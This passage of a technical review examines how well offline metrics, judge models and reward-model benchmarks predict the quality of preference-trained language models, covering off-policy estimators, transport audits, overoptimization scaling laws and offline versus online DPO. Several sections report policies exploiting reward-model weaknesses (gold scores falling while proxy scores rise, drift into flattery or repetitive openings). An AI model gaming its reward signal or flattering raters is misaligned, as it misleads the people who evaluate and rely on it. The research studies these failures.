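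The tests on real text used human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They aimed to estimate a newer model's win rate against a pool of opponents, using labels on other models' responses. For Chatbot Arena, those labels were for Koala-13B, an early open chat model. Five judge models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, supplied the scores, and a small trained network combined them.

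| Target policy | True win rate | Error, doubly robust | Error, PPI | Error, OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.7% | 6.5 points | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 75.5% | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers | 87.0% | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

OTROPE had the lowest average error each time. It also beat using the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge, which gave errors of 15 to 23 points. Both the judges and the transport weights mattered. For the mixture of Claude and human writers, the error was about 26 points with either one alone and 7.1 with both.

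The advantage is less certain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OTROPE's error was 2.2 points lower than the doubly robust estimator's, but it had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten runs, so the difference could be chance. The group also chose the amount of smoothing separately for each target policy. The doubly robust estimator had no true likelihoods and took its weights from a classifier trained to tell the two sets of responses apart, so these tests don't show how it would do with accurate weights. Most of the experiments also used more labelled responses than new ones, about 1,600 against 1,000 for Chatbot Arena. With 800 labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo, OTROPE's error rose to 4.5 points, compared with 7.7 for the doubly robust estimator.

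### What an embedding can miss

OTROPE works only if responses with similar embeddings have similar residuals. Suppose two answers are identical except that one recommends the right dose of a medicine and the other recommends ten times as much. Their embeddings are probably nearly identical. If the judge approves of both, its residual is zero for the first answer and strongly negative for the second.

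In the flattery example, if the embedding doesn't separate flattering answers from plain ones, the method gives all of them the same weight. Flattering answers then receive only about 1.3% of the total weight instead of 80%. The average estimate is 0.811, almost the same as the 0.813 from PPI, which doesn't correct for drift.

Xiang and colleagues' own tests show a similar loss. To speed up the matching, they compressed each embedding to 128 numbers. When they kept only 64, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 1.0 to 7.6 points, close to PPI's 8.0. With a majority vote of the judges, it rose from 1.3 to 10.6, compared with 10.8 for PPI. But for GPT-4 with the trained combination of judges, the error did not change.

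A more sophisticated embedding isn't always better. Replacing the embedding with a count of words and word pairs reduced the error for GPT-4 from 4.9 to 1.3 points. With a majority vote, the same change raised the error from 2.9 to 11.4 points, slightly worse than the doubly robust estimator's 10.5. An evaluator without labels for the new model couldn't tell which embedding was more accurate.

One can at least check whether the old responses lie near the new ones. The group compared each new response's distance to its nearest labelled neighbour with its distance to the nearest other new response. On Chatbot Arena, the two distances were about equal. On RewardBench 2, the labelled neighbour was nearly six times as far away as the nearest new response, and OTROPE's errors were larger. But this check uses the same embedding, so if the embedding can't separate right doses from wrong ones, the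 coverage will still look excellent.

### Labelling some of the new answers

All these methods estimate the judge's error on the new responses from labels on old ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest measuring it directly by labelling 50 to 200 of each new policy's responses and testing whether the average residual is zero. They call this a *transport audit* because it checks whether a calibration learned on one policy carries over to another.

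In their experiment, the copy, the changed system prompt and the larger Llama all passed, but the unhelpful policy failed. Its average residual was −0.31, meaning the calibrated judge had overrated it by nearly a third of the scale. When a policy fails, they recommend either recalibrating with labels from that policy or refusing to report a score. Their recommended 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time for the policies other than the unhelpful one.

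Landesberg and Narayan say that the unhelpful policy still ranked last, with a corrected score of about 0.48 against about 0.75 for the others. But if 0.48 is the corrected score, the uncorrected score was 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful policy first. The claim makes sense if 0.48 is the uncorrected score. Either way, the error of 0.31 is larger than the gap between the scores, so it could have reversed the ranking.

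Calibration can also fail when the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose a judge approves 70% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, and half of the old model's answers are good. Then 70% of the old model's approved answers are good, as are 30% of its rejected ones. If 90% of the new model's answers are good, the judge approves 66% of them, and applying the old model's rates gives an estimate of 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3, or 56%. The calibration pulls the estimate towards the old model's 50%.

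Landesberg and Narayan saw this bias in a separate experiment on preference pairs. When they changed the share of positive labels to 30% or 70% in the calibration data but kept it at about 51% in the test data, their estimates were off by 14 percentage points. An older correction, which uses the judge's error rates instead, had a bias below 1 point. Without such a shift, the older method was much less precise than theirs.

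An evaluator can use the audit's labels to correct the score as well as to test it. Adding the average residual on the new model's responses to the direct method's estimate gives PPI with labels from the model being evaluated. This needs no weights or embedding. In the flattery example, 50 such labels would give an estimate centred on 0.26 with a standard error of 0.04. The doubly robust estimator would need about 19,800 labels on the old model's responses to match that precision.

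A small audit can miss errors that could reverse the order of two similar models. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 labels and the strict significance level that Landesberg and Narayan used for four policies would miss an average error of 0.03 more than 80% of the time. Opposite errors on different kinds of prompt can also cancel out in the average, and Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking subgroups and different ranges of the judge's score separately.

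## Can the judge be trusted on the new model's answers?

Sampling fresh responses from the new model lets the judge score that model's own answers, but it doesn't make the scores accurate. Developers usually justify trusting a judge by reporting its accuracy, the share of stored pairs in which it prefers the response that people preferred. Other models wrote those responses, often before the new model existed, so a judge's accuracy is another offline preference metric and can fail for the same reasons as the rest. The chi-squared bound limits how fast a judge's error can grow with drift, and an audit with fresh human labels measures that error directly, but developers provide neither for most judges.

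A reward model's accuracy doesn't always carry over even from one set of stored pairs to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from smaller ones, then tested the large and small models on several datasets. One Llama reward model scored 15.7 points below its small teacher on test pairs from HelpSteer3, the dataset it was trained on, but 10.0 points above it on Anthropic's helpfulness data, so which of the two was more accurate depended on the dataset.

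### The judge's score rises while quality falls

Training a policy against a judge makes the problem much worse. The classic demonstration is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used most of those pairs to train *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored the policy's answers with both that proxy and the gold model.

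The proxy's score kept climbing as KL(π‖π_ref) grew, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

which peaks at d = α/2β. (This β is a fitted constant, not the penalty coefficient. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve that Rafailov and colleagues later applied to DPO.) The group settled on this formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more labels both led to better gold scores.

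Part of the gap between a judge's scores and true quality comes from selecting on noise. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. This judge ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If it picks the best of 16 answers, the pick's score will average 2.5 above the mean, but its true quality will average only 1.25 above the mean, because half of the score's excess is error. A perfect judge's pick would average 1.77 above the mean.

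But noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues show that it only makes true quality rise more slowly with the judge's score. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy might give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the policy would eventually write answers that are much too long.

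Retraining the judge as the policy drifts should help. If the policy moves the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels at each stage, their formula for reinforcement learning predicts a final gold score βd log k higher than with one reward model throughout. They did not test whether α and β stay the same at every stage, as this prediction assumes.

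Collecting more labels at the start buys less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies. They also prove a ceiling for an idealised case in which rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A policy can gain nothing by choosing responses that no comparison covers, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so

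$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and K large enough not to matter, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. Each tenfold increase in labels justifies about 2.3 more nats of drift. In the experiment, the peak gold score of the smallest proxies grew in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well.

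These experiments use a model as the gold standard, so they measure how much the proxy differs from that model but not how much that model differs from human judges. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

If the judge is the problem, a more accurate one may help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) tests this on creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is right. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that read two stories and named the better one. *Answer-only* judges learned by supervised fine-tuning to give the verdict immediately. *Reasoning* judges wrote out their thinking first and learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO.

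The labels for both kinds came from a gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. It agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs. On fixed pairs labelled by the gold judge, reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

The group then trained policies with online DPO, with each judge comparing every pair of new stories in both orders. The gold judge rated the resulting policies on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The table gives the difference between the best ratings reached by policies trained with each of the two kinds of judge.

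| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the less accurate answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average advantage over all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but they account only for the choice of comparisons. The group trained each policy once, so a second run might have changed some of the results.

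Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. The group saved seven checkpoints of a 4B reasoning judge as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one.

In one run, a 4B policy's rating from its own 4B reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. By the gold judge's ratings, the later policy would beat the earlier one only 15% of the time. At step 460, the 4B policy was even slightly behind a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had no special training, though it had been ahead ten steps earlier.

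Among answer-only judges, size was a better guide to results than accuracy. With a 4B policy, the 14B answer-only judge gave the best results, so it can help to use a judge larger than the model it trains. But among reasoning judges, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B one.

### How good is the gold judge?

All of this depends on a gold judge that is itself a learned model and gives its verdict without reasoning, so it may favour policies trained by judges like itself. The comparison is also confounded, because the two kinds of judge differ in their training method as well as in whether they reason.

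Raychev and colleagues checked the result with a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on 40 prompts from each of two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. They call this inconclusive, and it does leave open which kind of judge is better. But the Elo gaps for those two settings imply that the answer-only policies should have won about 60 of the 80, or 75%. That is well above the top of the interval, so the second judge's verdicts fit poorly with an advantage as large as the one measured with the gold judge.

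Another reason for suspicion is that, in one of those settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. Few human readers would want that from a creative writing model, but the gold judge can't detect the repetition because it compares only two stories at a time. We can be fairly confident that accuracy on fixed pairs didn't predict the gold judge's ratings, but not that answer-only judges train better writers.

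### Why accuracy misses what training needs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes have different effects on a policy. Suppose two judges each get 20% of pairs wrong. One makes its mistakes at random, so they push the policy in many directions and largely cancel out. The other's mistakes all favour the longer answer, so they add up, and the policy's answers grow longer as training continues.

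Raychev and colleagues express this with a short identity. If βΔ is the reward margin, a wrong label reverses its sign in the DPO loss, which changes the gradient by

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

The size and direction of ∇Δ depend on the pair, so two judges with identical error rates can produce very different policies. The pairs that matter are those the policy generates during training, which the fixed test set doesn't contain. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects more broadly that ranking accuracy counts every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, although reward errors affect training in different ways.

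### Does a benchmark score predict the trained policy?

Several groups have measured how closely a reward model's benchmark score tracks the quality of the policies it trains. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes to measure policy quality. They had nine reward models label responses from Llama 3.1 8B, trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the nine policies through Chatbot Arena.

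The best predictor of a policy's rating was its reward model's accuracy on human preferences from the same site, with a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine models, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and that doesn't account for this metric having been chosen as the best of many. RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark, was no help in choosing among the leading reward models, as their scores on it correlated negatively with the ratings. This doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign, because the group had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which left little variation in their scores.

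The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model had a rating of 1,204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version had a rating of 1,173, even though the larger reward model was more accurate at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Four of the nine policies ended up slightly below the untrained Llama, though within the margin of error.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used reward models in place of voters. They trained ten versions of one model, with different shares of the training labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. For each pairing, they optimised a policy against the proxy and measured what fraction of the possible gain in gold reward it achieved. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling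 and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

They compare this with what one would expect if a judge's errors were pure normal noise, as in the best-of-16 example. Accuracy would then settle the outcome. They give the relation as an integral and solve it numerically, but it simplifies. If a is the accuracy and s is the fraction of the judge's apparent gain that is real, then

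$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

At 60% accuracy, 10% of the gain would be real, rising to 50% at 75% accuracy and 90% at 90% accuracy. Their reward models did not all follow this curve. Although accuracies were similar, the gold reward barely fell as optimisation continued with one gold standard, but fell under nearly every proxy with another. These ten models differed only in label noise, so they should fit a noise model better than judges from different developers do.

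Mathematical answers can be checked for correctness, so judging them doesn't depend on taste. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the scores that 14 public reward models gave their best-of-n picks and the picks' actual accuracy. Benchmark results on RewardBench-style pairs explained about 3% of the variation in this gap between reward models (r² = 0.03).

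The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) also states that benchmarks for reward models "do not accurately predict the performance" of the models trained with those reward models.

### Which benchmarks predict better?

The 3% is mostly due to flaws in the response pairs. Kim and colleagues built 16 versions of their test and found that the choice of responses strongly affected the results. The figures below are for one of their two policies.

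| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r² with overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 |
| One, a person's solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, all GPT-4o in different styles | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
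| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

In the first row, a reward model can tell right solutions from wrong ones by style alone, without checking any mathematics. People's solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, whereas the machine-written ones were much longer. The third row shows that adding responses doesn't help if they are all variations on one model's answer. An optimised policy will explore many kinds of answer, and a test with only one kind can't show where the reward model is weak.

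*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may mislead when the policy's outputs differ from the benchmark's, but testing on the policy's own outputs does not consistently help. When Wen and colleagues replaced the RewardBench responses with samples from the model they were about to optimise, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n sampling and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. A likely reason is that these samples came from the policy before optimisation, whereas the judge's errors do harm after the policy has drifted.

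The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the pairs contrasted very good answers with middling ones. For best-of-n sampling, which moves the policy less, pairs of middling and poor answers were the most informative. Both results make sense if a benchmark needs to test the judge on the answers that optimisation will produce. Prompts matter for the same reason. Under best-of-n sampling, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, while the correlation for other kinds of prompt was at most 0.34. Using five responses per prompt instead of two gave a small improvement.

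Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's score on its worst category predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average score did, raising the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Robustness to harmless changes in wording may also be worth testing. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) report in *reWordBench* that policies trained with more robust reward models won up to 59% of comparisons against those trained with a standard one.

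Newer benchmarks have adopted some of these ideas. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can find the one correct answer among four, using mostly human prompts that no public test had used. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The paper reports that scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but describes the benchmark as only a helpful signal for PPO. It also reports that PPO can do much worse when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models. The benchmark scores the reward model alone, so it can't capture this effect, and choosing the top model on the leaderboard may be a mistake.

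A benchmark can also be fitted too closely to one measure of success. In Kim and colleagues' tests, one benchmark design had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimisation but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another design exceeded 0.83 for PPO results.

### A bad teacher can be a fair examiner

Nearly all of this evidence concerns judges used as training signals, so it doesn't show that the same judges are bad at evaluating a policy that wasn't trained against them.

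The judge in the best-of-16 example makes errors as large as the real differences in quality. If a policy has never been optimised against this judge, the errors are unrelated to what the policy writes, and they average out to almost nothing over a few thousand responses. The judge's average score is then nearly exact, even though it gets a quarter of individual pairs wrong. The average is badly inflated only for answers the judge helped to select, where it is 2.5 when the true value is 1.25.

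Averaging can work well, as Frick and colleagues' data show. GPT-4o agreed with only 67.7% of individual human votes, but its ranking of 20 existing chat models had a correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. The reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with 66.6% of votes, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.93. Some of the disagreement on individual votes comes from noise in the votes.

Across the nine reward models that the group used for training, there was also almost no correlation between how well a reward model ranked the 20 chat models and how good a policy it trained. With only nine models, it is hard to rule out a true correlation of 0.5 in either direction, but there is no sign that reward models that rank better also train better policies. An average over some 1,600 comparisons per model can hide the kind of rare, consistent error that a policy would learn to exploit during training.

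So a second judge can often reveal the first one's errors. In the best-of-16 example, a new judge with equally large but independent errors would give the selected answers the correct average of 1.25. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, the average would be about 1.87, and half of the inflation would remain.

It is hard to make a judge independent of the training signal. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when human approval supplies both the training signal and the evaluation, the failures of the two will be correlated. A policy that has learned to flatter one set of raters will probably do well with another. The same applies to judge models that share a base model or a source of labels. A policy can also drift into answers that a judge scores wrongly for reasons unrelated to training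 against that judge, as in the earlier example of a model that began to flatter.

Raychev and colleagues' experiment has this weakness at several points. The gold judge never trained a policy directly, but it labelled the training data for all the judges in the table, and all of them were Qwen3 models. They also used the gold judge to choose the checkpoints that the second judge, another answer-only Qwen3 model, then compared. They suggest that fine-tuned judges may fall back on their base model's preferences when the stories become unfamiliar. If so, the gold judge and the answer-only judges could agree for reasons unrelated to writing quality. Comparing the gold judge with its base model on early and late stories would test this, but only human readers could show which policy writes better.

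## When do offline metrics still predict behaviour?

Most of the failures so far involve models that have drifted far from their starting point, or long responses that the stored pairs barely cover. Offline metrics predict behaviour better when drift is small, when the pairs come from a recent version of the model, when the model chooses among few actions, or when the candidates differ greatly. The evidence for these four conditions is uneven, and some of it concerns training more than measurement.

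### The first steps of training

Small drift and recent pairs work together. Suppose the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, independently, and the labels follow the raters' preferences. At the start of training, when π equals π_ref, the DPO loss and the win rate over the reference model have gradients that point in exactly opposite directions:

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = 2\beta\,\nabla\,\mathrm{WinRate}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

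At the start of training, every reward margin is zero, where the slope of −log σ is −1/2, so all pairs carry equal weight. A response that beats the reference model's other responses with probability p is preferred in a fraction p of its pairs and rejected in the rest, so training pushes its log-likelihood in proportion to 2p − 1. The gradient of the win rate pushes it in proportion to p. The two gradients point in the same direction, because the constant −1 pushes every response equally, and equal pushes cancel out when probabilities sum to one.

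A small training step that lowers the loss therefore raises the win rate by the decrease in loss divided by 2β. Suppose the reference model writes each of two responses, y₁ and y₂, half the time, 75% of raters prefer y₁, and β is 0.1. A policy that writes y₁ 60% of the time has an average loss 0.0050 lower than the reference model's. This predicts a gain of 2.5 percentage points, which matches the actual rise in win rate from 50% to 52.5%.

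The offline loss stops predicting behaviour once the policy has moved far enough. In the earlier example with β = 1, the policy that writes y₁ 95% of the time has a higher loss than the reference model but beats it 61% of the time. The relation also needs many pairs, and it applies to the loss, not to ranking accuracy, which changes only when a pair changes order. Razin and colleagues' chat models trained on a limited set of their own responses and still ended up refusing less often. Early in training, the loss and behaviour can agree despite some mismatch in the data, as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

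### When the model picks from a short menu

Importance weighting fails on long text because a response's weight is a product over hundreds of tokens. If a system makes only a few discrete choices and leaves the text to a model that doesn't change, most of that product disappears. Let a be the choice, y the text that follows, and p the text generator. Then

$$w = \frac{\pi(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a)}{\mu(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a)} = \frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}$$

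In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) used this structure to evaluate a health coach built on a Qwen3 model. At each turn, the policy chose a tool (web search, code, email or none) and a style (concise or detailed), giving eight possible combinations. Seven students produced 350 turns and rated 280 of them. Ozolcer and Bae used these logs to estimate how four other policies would have performed, including one that always uses a tool and one that never does.

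They clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of turns. That is far better than anything in the free-text experiments, but it is only modestly reassuring, because a weight of 49 escapes clipping and a few such weights could dominate so small a log. The system also hadn't recorded the probabilities of its choices, so they had to reconstruct them, and the reconstructions for tools had an average calibration error of about 16 percentage points.

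Always using a tool had the highest estimated value, 0.304, against 0.044 for never using one, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198). For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations, a likely harm that the average didn't show. With seven users in four groups, that estimate may come from one or two people, and moderate weights don't make up for so small a sample.

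Ozolcer and Bae say that they do not "claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". Their method keeps the logged conversation up to each turn fixed and estimates the reward a different choice would have received at that turn. But a different choice early on would have changed what the user wrote next. Evaluating whole conversations would require multiplying the weights of all the turns. If the squared weight averaged 1.5 at each turn, the squared product would average about 440 over 15 turns, roughly the length of a session in this study. The 23 sessions would then have an effective sample size of about 0.05.

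The method therefore suits decisions such as which tool, prompt or model should handle a request. It doesn't work when preference training has changed the model's text, because the two generators would no longer cancel.

### Telling very different rankers apart

An offline metric can also predict behaviour when the candidates differ by more than a few hundred training steps. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, larger models classified preference pairs more accurately and wrote better summaries, even though accuracy couldn't identify the best checkpoint at any one size.

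Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, report the most favourable result for an offline metric. They trained three kinds of ranker on the same TL;DR pairs: an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the DPO loss but no reference model, and an ordinary DPO policy, with its implicit reward as the score. On held-out pairs, the likelihoods of the recorded choices were, in that order, 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526 for Pythia 1.4B, and 0.610, 0.598 and 0.545 for Pythia 2.8B, where guessing gives 0.5. Each ranker then picked the best of up to 25 summaries written by one policy, and GPT-4o judged the picks. When there were enough summaries to choose from, the order of the win rates matched the order of the likelihoods.

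Three rankers would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, so the match at two model sizes is encouraging but not conclusive. The metric's success here also makes sense, because the task was itself to rank responses that another policy had written. The result supports using validation likelihood to choose a reward model, at least for moderate selection among ordinary summaries, but it doesn't show that a policy with a better score writes better summaries.

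### When should offline and online training agree?

Swamy and colleagues also ask why learning from fresh samples should help. A reward model labels those samples, and all its information about people's preferences comes from the stored pairs, so sampling can't add any.

Offline and online training provably have the same best solutions under ideal conditions. The simplest version of the proof has no reference model. Any policy can serve as a reward function by scoring each response by its log-likelihood. If reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions, fitting either one to the stored preference pairs finds the same function, log π̂(y|x), where π̂ is the policy fitted offline. The online method then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy. That policy is proportional to the exponential of the reward, and the exponential of log π̂ is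 π̂, so both methods produce the same policy.

The proof assumes perfect optimisation and, when there is a reference model, a network that can represent the ideal policies. It doesn't require good coverage, but it doesn't guarantee good policies either, because the two methods can have the same bad solutions when the preference pairs leave much of the policy undetermined.

In practice, offline and online training gave different results. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports their win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge. Both methods used the same loss, settings and stored human preferences. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new preference pair.

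| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training doesn't explain the gap, because the smaller model still did better with online data than with a second offline pass. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training added only about half a point. The gap also persisted when all the stored pairs came from the fine-tuned model itself.

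Swamy and colleagues conclude that the assumption of a shared set of functions fails in practice, even though a reward model and a policy may have almost the same architecture. Judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Training a reward model is therefore in effect a search through a smaller set, and the online step considers only policies that are optimal for a simple reward. Two results fit this account. In the likelihoods above, the ordinary reward model predicted held-out choices better than either policy did, and a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the policy's size.

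Two experiments tested the explanation on tasks where judging a summary should be no easier than writing one. With two-word summaries, an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and adding an online round gave 0.352. The two-word result could also have occurred because stored pairs cover short outputs better. The ROUGE-L summaries were not limited to two words, so they are better evidence for the explanation.

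The theorem describes when two policies should be equally good once training is finished. It does not establish whether ranking accuracy or loss tracks a policy's quality during training.

### Online training is not always better

*CroCo* reports a case in which offline DPO outperformed online DPO. The offline run trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs of the model's own responses, which an outside reward model had scored. This raised its average on a set of Danish tests by about 0.6 points after 200 steps, and the gain persisted. Online DPO, with the same reward model scoring new responses during training, stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model.

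The paper attributes the result to the online policy exploiting the reward model's biases. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The online run failed to improve but didn't get clearly worse, and it used 16 responses per prompt, while the offline dataset used 64. The group tested one language and describes the result as only suggestive.

Online training can work even with an outside reward model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a paper from Meta, also used one to train Llama 3.1 8B on chat prompts. With a version of GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 83.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.2% for offline DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were 60.1% and 38.3%. One difference from the Danish tests, which mostly check language understanding and knowledge, is that AlpacaEval 2 uses a model to judge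 open-ended answers, and the reward model had learned to predict that kind of judgement.

The offline pairs in *CroCo* were also unusually favourable, since the model had written them just before training. When *CroCo* used responses from a different model, aya-3B, the average gain over seven languages fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2, although the Danish gain rose from 1.1 to 1.7. Aya-3B is a third of the trained model's size, so the small overall drop could reflect weaker responses as well as distance from the policy. All of these results are about training, and *CroCo* doesn't compare an offline metric with the benchmark scores over a run, so it can't show that such a metric would have found the best checkpoint.

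Prompts can change as well as responses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. GPT-5-nano compared the summaries with reference summaries. For Llama 3.1 8B, trained only on Reddit data, the win rates were:

| Method | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap (points) |
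|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (offline) | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO (online) | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO (online) | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO did much better on Reddit posts, which it was trained on, and lost far more when tested on news. But all three methods scored within two points of one another on news, so DPO's larger gap comes from its advantage on Reddit posts, not from unusually poor news summaries. Two other offline methods in the study did do worse than GRPO on news. The pattern also depends on the model. With OLMo-3-7B and Reddit data alone, DPO's gap was about one point or less, while GRPO's was 8.3.

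These are win rates on the models' own summaries, so they don't test offline metrics directly. They do show that even win rates on a model's own outputs can mislead when the prompts differ from those in the intended application. A developer with only Reddit prompts would have found DPO 27 points better than GRPO, although the two were equally good in the application. A score computed on stored Reddit pairs can't be expected to be more reliable.

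The judge matters here too. In another test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers to engineering questions and evaluated them on cooking questions. Quality seemed to carry over well, but some answers treated cooking as an engineering problem. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the field, the win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

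### Finding the turning point

A developer can use offline metrics during a run and check regularly whether they still predict behaviour. The check that takes the least compute is to estimate KL(π‖π_ref) on fresh samples at each checkpoint. Under the lognormal model, 500 responses are enough to estimate a divergence of 5 nats to within about 0.3 nats. If μ's likelihoods are available, the developer can also use the same samples to estimate KL(π‖μ).

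A sudden jump in KL divergence can be a useful warning, even though the 2024 experiments showed that quality doesn't peak at a fixed divergence. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that stops a training run when the proportional increase in KL divergence exceeds a threshold for several consecutive steps. This rule can detect instability but will miss slow drift. A divergence that grows by 1% per step multiplies by about 145 over 500 steps without crossing a 5% threshold.

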